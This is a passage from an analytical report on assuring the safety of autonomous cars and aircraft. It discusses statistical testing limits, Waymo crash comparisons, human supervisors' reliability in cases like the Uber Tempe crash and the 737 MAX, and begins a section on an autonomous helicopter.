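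Both pairs considered the target meaningful. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the target hardly seems too strict for one of many critical systems. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when everything else has them. The standards have mostly kept the exemption. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

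### Kalra and Paddock's miles

Road traffic has a less demanding target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours of driving. That is about 270 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition on an airliner.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that developers would have to drive autonomous vehicles hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The 275 million miles in the table are enough only if nobody dies. To estimate a death rate near that of human drivers to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths over roughly 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to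 have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all.

The calculation assumes that every mile is equally risky, that crashes are independent, that the cars do not change, and that the test miles resemble the miles the public will drive. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real fleets. One software fault can cause several crashes on the same foggy morning, and a hundred million miles in Phoenix would provide little evidence about how safely the cars drive in Boston in the snow.

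Kalra and Paddock asked whether companies could prove their cars safe before releasing them, and their answer still holds. They also showed, in effect, which safety claims driving can support. Americans are injured on the road about 70 times as often as they are killed, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough to support a similar claim about injuries.

### Adding what engineers already believe

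Before a car goes on the road, engineers have evidence about it from simulations, track tests and design reviews, and an assessor who ignores this evidence loses useful information. Bayesian inference combines it with operating experience, but normally requires the assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can do with much confidence. Two assessors who agree on everything they know may make different assumptions about the rest and get very different answers.

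Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only a limited belief, then derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method is meant to prevent dangerously optimistic claims. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to driverless cars.

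In a simple case, an assessor has confidence θ that a car's death rate is no higher than ε, a demanding engineering goal, and has no further opinion. The claim to be supported is that the rate is no higher than p. The most pessimistic possibility is that a good car only just meets the goal, and that a bad car is only just worse than the claim, since such a car is the hardest to expose. After n miles without a death:

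confidence in the claim = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Let p be the human rate and ε a tenth of it. If the assessor starts with 50% confidence that the car meets the goal, 100 million clean miles raise the confidence that it is at least as safe as people to 73%. Getting to 95% takes 300 million. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Confidence beforehand that the car is ten times as safe as people | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
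|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |
| 1% | 769 million |

An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles of driving. This makes the method attractive but also dangerous, because a company that wants to launch soon has a strong incentive to feel confident. An authority would have to ask for the prior belief before the driving began, and for the evidence behind it. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that the method could make testing feasible for developers whose confidence is already fairly high, provided that all the miles come from the same version of the software.

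Earlier evidence reduces the required testing by less in aviation. Even if an assessor is already 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault, it would take about 750 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence that the program fails no more than once per billion hours. At this level, nearly all the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence.

A small remaining doubt about a system's reliability can also greatly raise the worst-case estimate of its chance of failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers experts who attach a confidence to a claimed failure probability. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. If the expert can say nothing about how often the system would fail if that claim were wrong,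 then at worst it would fail every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could therefore be slightly over 1%, about a thousand times the claimed figure.

The simple formula also assumes that the miles driven are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped that assumption and found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long run of successes. A perfect record may mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests were so alike that they amounted to one test repeated many times. The longer the run, the more likely the second explanation seems to a sceptical assessor. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a clean one, but otherwise each additional failure greatly increases the testing required.

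In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, one of the researchers behind the driverless-car work defended this way of reasoning as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and complained that companies still make them on seriously inadequate evidence.

### What driverless fleets have shown so far

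The largest record belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly all the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
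|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human benchmark, which are probably larger.

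The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 7 with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that this latest comparison divided crashes into eleven types and likewise found the largest reduction at intersections.

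The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Driverless companies have had to report scratches that no ordinary driver would mention, so a raw comparison with human drivers would be unfair to them. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles between 2021 and 2024. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a famous company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and counted every "maybe" against the driverless vehicles by treating it as a "yes".

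This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Waymo hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
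| From the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

The overall result is strong, but the cyclist figure is based on only three crashes, so Waymo's rate of cyclist crashes could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures, from five times as many miles, show 9 injury crashes with cyclists instead of an expected 65, so the apparent problem was probably chance or a difference in reporting.

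About half of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues accept that this lowers Waymo's injury rate. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries.

None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but that is weak evidence that the fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. On comparable streets, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national figure of 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have a one in three chance of having none.

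Over 271 million miles, the same rate would predict about six fatal crashes. Zero or one would be hard to explain by luck, but two would not be unusual enough to rule luck out. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes that they did little to cause. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame, but with so few events, one such crash can change the result.

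All of this concerns one company. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for the others because those companies publish few or no mileage figures. They judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes serious enough to count, but without mileage figures nobody can tell from that number whether Cruise's cars were safer than Waymo's.

### Safer than which driver?

The average driver is a convenient standard because states already collect the data, but the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that impaired drivers cover 2% of all miles and cause 30% of fatal crashes. Everyone else's rate is then 71% of the average, and an autonomous car would need 385 million miles without a fatal crash, rather than 275 million, to show that it matches them. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want the comparison with unimpaired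 drivers.

Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a driverless service safe. Streetsblog USA makes the objection more bluntly in the headline of *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety officials, has the opposite concern, that the public expects these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that people cause. Both can be right. Crashing less often than the average driver is a good reason to let a service continue, but it is still worth asking how the service could have avoided its remaining crashes.

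*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a tougher comparison, a study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles that set Waymo against people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. These reductions are only slightly smaller than those against drivers in general, so newer cars do not explain them. Nobody has produced a similar rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Great Britain's standard of a "competent and careful" driver, which is meant to exclude bad driving, therefore has no crash rate.

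Even the average crash rate for human drivers is hard to establish. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times Teoh and colleagues' figure of 1.27. The two methods differ, but both are defensible. Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that drivers never report, which raises its figure by about half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and average over the whole urban area.

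Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67. Against the lower benchmark, its reduction would be 47% rather than 90%, and that comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that would not reach a police report. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the benchmark, but with either one, Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is about what the data support.

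### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli did find that testing is practical for one kind of system, which receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can finish the testing needed for the aviation target in 16 days. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs every second, so testers have no idle time to skip. The prescribing system is closer to the first case, because a computer could run it on thousands of invented patients in an afternoon. But physicians would have to judge whether each prescription is right, and at five minutes each, checking 30,000 would take them 2,500 hours.

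For vehicles, most of the gain comes from leaving out the uneventful miles. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that such encounters cause no more than one crash per billion miles. The car may then fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Showing this would take three billion miles on the road without such a crash, or 30,000 simulated encounters without one. At 30 seconds each, a single computer could run those encounters in about ten days.

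The result depends on how often dangerous cut-ins occur, which has to come from driving records rather than the simulator. If they are five times more frequent than assumed, the crash rate will be five times higher too. The result also depends on whether the car behaves in the simulator as it does on the road, which the simulator cannot show either. Suppose spray from a real lorry blinds the radar in one encounter out of 1,000, but the simulated spray does not. The true crash rate from cut-ins would then be more than ten times the limit, however many simulations the developer ran.

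To rule out such a flaw on the road, the developer would need 3,000 real cut-ins without a crash, which would take 300 million miles of driving. That is a tenth of the road test the simulator was supposed to replace, but more than Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Developers can stage the 3,000 cut-ins on a test track, with real spray and soft targets. They can also check whether the simulator correctly predicts common events, such as hard braking. Either would be useful evidence, though a simulator that predicts hard braking correctly can still be wrong about the rare conditions in which cars crash.

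Some systems are easier to simulate than cars, which constantly interact with people. Bloomfield and colleagues think developers may be able to do enough testing of a complete system if they can automate the tests or show that a simulation is realistic. This might be possible for a machine that inspects pipes in a closed plant.

### What the numbers mean for the four positions

The arithmetic supports EASA's decision to begin learning assurance at Level C. A major failure is allowed no more than once in 100,000 hours, so 300,000 hours without one would be enough to show that the limit is met. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect those hours in one year. The same fleet would need 100 years to show that the Level B limit is met, so extending the process to more critical functions would require an argument other than a failure-free flight record.

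Supporters of monitors can split a failure rate that is too low to measure into two figures that testers can measure. Suppose the learned component needs the monitor to intervene once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor fails in one intervention out of 100,000. The combined system then fails once per billion hours. Testers could support the component's figure with 30,000 clean hours and the monitor's with 300,000 successful interventions on a test bench. But the test interventions have to resemble those the component will actually need, and engineers will have few real examples to compare because one occurs only every 10,000 hours. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant programs also applies here, unless the monitor is simple enough for proof to replace most of the testing.

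Licensing is affected most, because it depends on experience that accumulates after release. Ten million miles without a death cannot rule out a death rate about 27 times that of human drivers, so an authority that widened a licence on that basis alone would be guessing. It also has to look at more frequent events, such as injuries and airbag crashes, and to have good evidence before release. Learning from experience also raises a moral problem, because by the time a record is long enough to expose cars that are just over the limit, such cars would on average have killed three people.

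The fleet data fit the combined approach best. Waymo's crash rate is the result of its software, remote assistants, maintenance, maps and choice of streets, so it is evidence about the whole arrangement. It would not show that the same software was safe at a company with dirty sensors and half the staff. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report the missing mileage data by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. An authority that approves the whole arrangement could make this reporting a condition of approval.

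## Can a human supervisor be relied on to catch the machine's failures?

When nobody can show that a machine fails rarely enough by itself, the usual remedy is to have a person watch it and step in. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument against relying on this in *Ironies of Automation*, which drew on the study of industrial plants. She argued that designers who distrust operators automate everything they know how to and leave the operators with the hardest tasks, while automation takes away the daily practice that made people good at them.

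An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched for some years may control the plant like a beginner. That operator takes over only when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to find out, but someone who has to act seconds after an alarm doesn't have time.

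Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described remained.

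The evidence on skill loss is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument suggests. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental skills that manual flight requires and that a supervisor needs to notice when something is wrong, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

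### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This claim came from experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Mackworth's volunteers had about 24 double steps an hour to keep them alert, whereas the supervisor of a reliable machine may wait months for a failure.

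People also monitor a system less carefully when a machine is monitoring it too. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same gauges and no aid. Professionals might do better than these students.

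The same thing happened on a public road on 18 March 2018, when an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Time before impact | The software | The operator in the driver's seat |
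|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Also classifies her as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicts her path correctly | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator | Looking down |
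| About 1 second | Does not brake hard | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Still in control at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so could only soften a crash. That left the last 1.2 seconds to the operator. Drivers in experiments need, on average, more than twice that long to take back control, so an alert at that moment would have come too late for most people. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but only by noticing Herzberg without an alert while the software appeared to be working normally.

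The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of complacency about automation. They also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which increased the remaining operator's workload. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but rarely checked the recordings.

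Fortune (2019) also reports that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and that Uber told investigators its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber was therefore counting on the operator to make up for a missing requirement while removing the other protections against a lapse. The operator was on the second loop of an established route, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A safety analysis has to assume the level of attention operators actually pay in those conditions rather than the level they promise in training.

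### How quickly drivers take back control

Supervision is easier if the machine detects when it is reaching its limits and alerts the supervisor. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control, with 4,556 participants and 520 average times from different experimental conditions. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

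To find out what made the difference, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Effect on the average time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver's eyes are closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic is present* | 0.49 seconds slower |
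| The driver is looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| The car asks the driver to take over, instead of giving no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| The driver has already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| The request uses sound or vibration, not only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds faster |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Drivers respond faster when they have less time, so slow takeovers are partly a choice. An earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better, and Liang (2025) describes the evidence in the same way. The review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds.

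An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. As an illustration, suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times. About 6% of drivers would need more than 5 seconds, 0.8% more than 7, and 0.05% more than 10. If only one driver in 10,000 may be late, the car would have to give nearly 12 seconds' warning, about four times the average. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the distribution doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep.

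These results also apply mainly to failures that the machine detects. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car signaled the driver to take over. Uber's car gave no such signal, and no machine will give one for an error it does not detect. Only five of the studies used a real car, and most participants in a simulator expect that something will eventually happen.

### One airline pilot instead of two

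Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, and a colleague normally checks their work. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a research project, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

In one part of *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In each run, the captain left the cockpit to "rest" and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger's illness came and went before turning critical. In the other, one hydraulic system failed over the North Atlantic, and a second failed as the captain sat down again. Captains were supposed to take no action and make no decisions for 15 minutes after the wake-up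 call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

All nine pilots called the captain back within about three minutes of the hydraulic failure, for which they had a clear rule. They had to use their own judgement about the sick passenger. Four called after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited for the last one, when a doctor asked for an immediate diversion.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose where to divert without waiting for the captain to return and recover. Four of those eight crews later changed that decision. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport, and discovered the mistake only when the two pilots went through the decision together. Another accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because this set off a second warning.

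The lone pilots gave the hydraulic failure a median score of 7.9 out of 10 for mental demand, and two gave it the maximum. The median fell to 6.8 once the captain was back on duty. With the sick passenger, however, the median rose from 3 to 4 after the captain returned, perhaps because the emergency was by then more serious. The researchers compared periods within each run and had no runs with two pilots on duty throughout, so they could not separate the effect of being alone from the way the scenario developed. They say nine crews are too few to estimate how often such errors occur. Even if all nine had performed perfectly, a failure rate as high as 28% would have been compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

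The captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, usually by helping with calculations or joining in the decision. Several called the rule artificial, and the captains had not actually been asleep.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared one pilot with two in the project's overall assessment, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, by going through some 25 situations, from a radio call to an engine fire. (In eMCOs, one pilot flies alone during the cruise; in SiPOs, there is one pilot throughout the flight.) For each situation, they described how two pilots handle it and asked what would replace the second pilot. They drew on the simulator results, published research, a survey of pilots and interviews with industry.

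In many situations the cross-check was missing. Software could do some of the checking for predictable tasks, but the researchers found no solution for the rest, and a pilot checking their own decision can repeat the original mistake. A colleague's ability to notice illness is also hard to replace. In an older simulation, crew members took 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated, and no single instrument could detect every form of incapacitation as reliably. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask, and grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

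In a separate experiment with only five crews, those whose solo period had just ended early handled an engine fire as well as the others did, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. This is weaker than finding that one pilot is less safe, partly because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the equipment they plan to install. EASA accepted the conclusion for present cockpit designs. It intends to develop new technology, such as alertness monitoring, in cockpits that still have two pilots, and to consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial there.

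### The response that Boeing assumed

Certification sometimes assumes that pilots will respond in a particular way without measuring how often they do. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of this. The aircraft's MCAS software moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

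According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing expected that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure that ends with switching off the electric trim. Boeing therefore classed the failure as major rather than catastrophic.

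Boeing tested these expectations in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, with little else to distract them. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, and it made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

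On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Based on the flight data, the electric trim was probably on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

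Boeing's classification allowed MCAS to activate by mistake about once in 100,000 flight hours, although a catastrophe may happen only once in a billion. Boeing was in effect assuming that crews would fail to handle at most one in 10,000 of these events. The NTSB examined three flights on which MCAS activated by mistake, and two of them crashed. Other crews may have dealt with the fault without reporting it, but two crashes would match the assumed rate only if there had been about 20,000 such events.

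*Test assumptions faulty during 737 Max design, says NTSB* (2019), an article from the aviation news outlet AIN, adds that the FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions but did not make clear how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed, though the NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB wanted future tests to "consider the effect of all possible flight deck alerts and indications". To do that, testers should inject the fault itself and not just its most obvious symptom.

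### Failures that people rescued

On a third flight, the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading. After several nose-down movements they noticed the pattern, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off for good and flew to the destination with manual trim. Even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed, according to the NTSB, but they had time to experiment and found a solution.

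After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the control-feel system. The aircraft crashed on its next flight. A rescue can hide a hazard because flights that arrive safely get much less investigation than those that don't.

In 2008, false sensor data led the flight computers of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, to pitch the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Although no procedure covered the situation, the pilots regained control, distrusted the automation from then on and landed at the nearest suitable airport.

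Authorities record accidents carefully but rarely record the times people prevent them, so people look mainly like a source of error. In 2019, NASA researchers tried to correct this. They took an estimate that crews deal with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights and compared it with ten years of accidents, most of them attributed to human error. They calculated that pilots handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident caused by human error. This ratio overstates how often pilots prevent accidents, since most of the malfunctions were minor and would not have caused one anyway, but it does show how much routine correction is missing from accident statistics. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate, even though their own procedures and automation would seldom work without it.

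These cases are consistent with the experiments. People are poor at monitoring a machine that almost never fails, but they are often good at working out an unfamiliar problem once they know they have one, provided they have a few minutes and controls that work. An analysis that assigns them a single reliability figure will misjudge one of these abilities.

### Remote assistants

Remote assistants at driverless taxi companies respond to requests for help instead of watching every vehicle, so the companies rely mostly on what people do well. In November 2023 Cruise said that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, that its cars were receiving help 2–4% of the time, and that assistants answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. On those figures, an assistant would have had an average of 0.3 to 0.8 requests in progress, which is manageable unless many requests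 arrive at once.

A three-second response is quick for a stopped car, but a car moving at 25 mph covers about 34 metres in that time, so it still has to handle sudden hazards itself. Assistants who answer only when asked also cannot protect against a failure that the car does not detect.

The figures also measure how available the assistants were, not how often they were right. To measure accuracy, a company would have to review a random sample of requests afterwards, with more time and better information than the assistant had. Waymo's low crash rates put some limit on how much harm bad advice can be doing, but they could reflect either accurate assistants or cars that are good at refusing bad advice.

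### Why the misses come together

The simple calculation that multiplies a machine's fault rate by its supervisor's miss rate is valid only if the supervisor is as good at catching the machine's actual failures as at catching problems in general. Often this is not so, because darkness, glare and clutter make a scene hard for cameras and people alike. In this invented example, one pedestrian encounter in ten happens at night:

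| Encounters | Machine misses the pedestrian | Supervisor misses the pedestrian | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (90%) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Night (10%) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 50,000 |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives one joint miss in about 316,000 encounters. The true rate is more than six times higher, because almost all the machine's misses occur at night, when the supervisor is also least reliable.

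In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time, so inattention, rather than a difficult scene, linked the operator's failure to the machine's. The better a machine performs, the less closely people watch it, so improving the machine can make its supervisor less reliable. If engineers cut the fault rate from one in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, but the supervisor's miss rate rises from one in 100 faults to one in ten, the accident rate stays the same.

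On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor both triggered a dangerous nose-down movement and set off misleading warnings in the cockpit, so the fault that required the pilots to intervene also made it harder for them to do so. An analyst would treat a sensor shared by two computers as a single point of failure, and should do the same when a computer and a pilot depend on it.

### When supervision can be credited

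A manufacturer that relies on a supervisor to catch the machine's failures should have to show that the person has enough time, information, practice and authority to do so. Each of these can be tested before approval.

Under Bainbridge's rule, a person can handle a failure if the process can safely be left for several minutes while someone works out what is wrong. If the process becomes dangerous within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. When the time available falls between these two cases, thoroughly practised reactions can give the operator some extra time. Testers can measure the slowest responses as well as the average, but they need many people, because a participant who has taken over once is a second faster the next time. To show with 95% confidence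 that the miss rate is no higher than one in ten, they need 29 people who each face one surprise and all catch it, and to show that it is no higher than one in 100, they need 299.

The best way to test whether supervisors have the information they need is to create the real fault, with all its alarms and false readings, and record whether they identify the problem. Testers can choose faults from the machine's record of failures, which also shows whether supervisors fail in the same scenes as the machine. They should then check what the supervisor could still see if the machine's display were wrong, since a person with no other source of information can only repeat the machine's error.

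The people in the trial should be ordinary supervisors, tested well into an uneventful shift and after the longest gap in practice that the operating organisation allows. Testing expert pilots who trained the day before would make supervision look more reliable than it is. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, and noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least experience. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so some of that training has to teach general ways to diagnose problems.

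Authority includes having a control that works in the situation where it will be needed. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim, which would have been the easiest way to undo what MCAS had done. Testers should therefore try the override from the worst state the machine could leave behind. Supervisors also have to feel free to use it. Pilots in the A350 trials worried about waking a captain for no good reason, and some said they would have waited longer on a real flight. A trial can include false alarms to see whether people hesitate to stop the machine after having stopped it needlessly, and a certification authority can ask what happened to the last few employees who stopped it needlessly.

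The safety analysis should then use the miss rate that the trials support, even if the manufacturer believes the true rate is lower, and the equipment has to provide the rest of the protection.

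## Does an approval still hold in unforeseen conditions and after updates?

Testers examine a system under particular conditions, with one version of its software. Once in service, the system operates in other conditions and its developers update the software. A series of helicopter flights in 2017 and 2018 provides unusually detailed evidence of what can happen when a system operates outside the conditions its testers prepared.

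### A helicopter that chose where to land

In the United States Navy and Marine Corps, a fully qualified pilot decides whether to land a helicopter on unprepared ground. Pilots judge a site with a checklist called SWEEP, which covers size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello, Jewell and Xu analysed flights on which software made this decision in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*. Aurora Flight Sciences had developed the software for the Office of Naval Research and installed it in a UH-1 helicopter with a laser scanner. The FAA required a qualified pilot on board for every flight.

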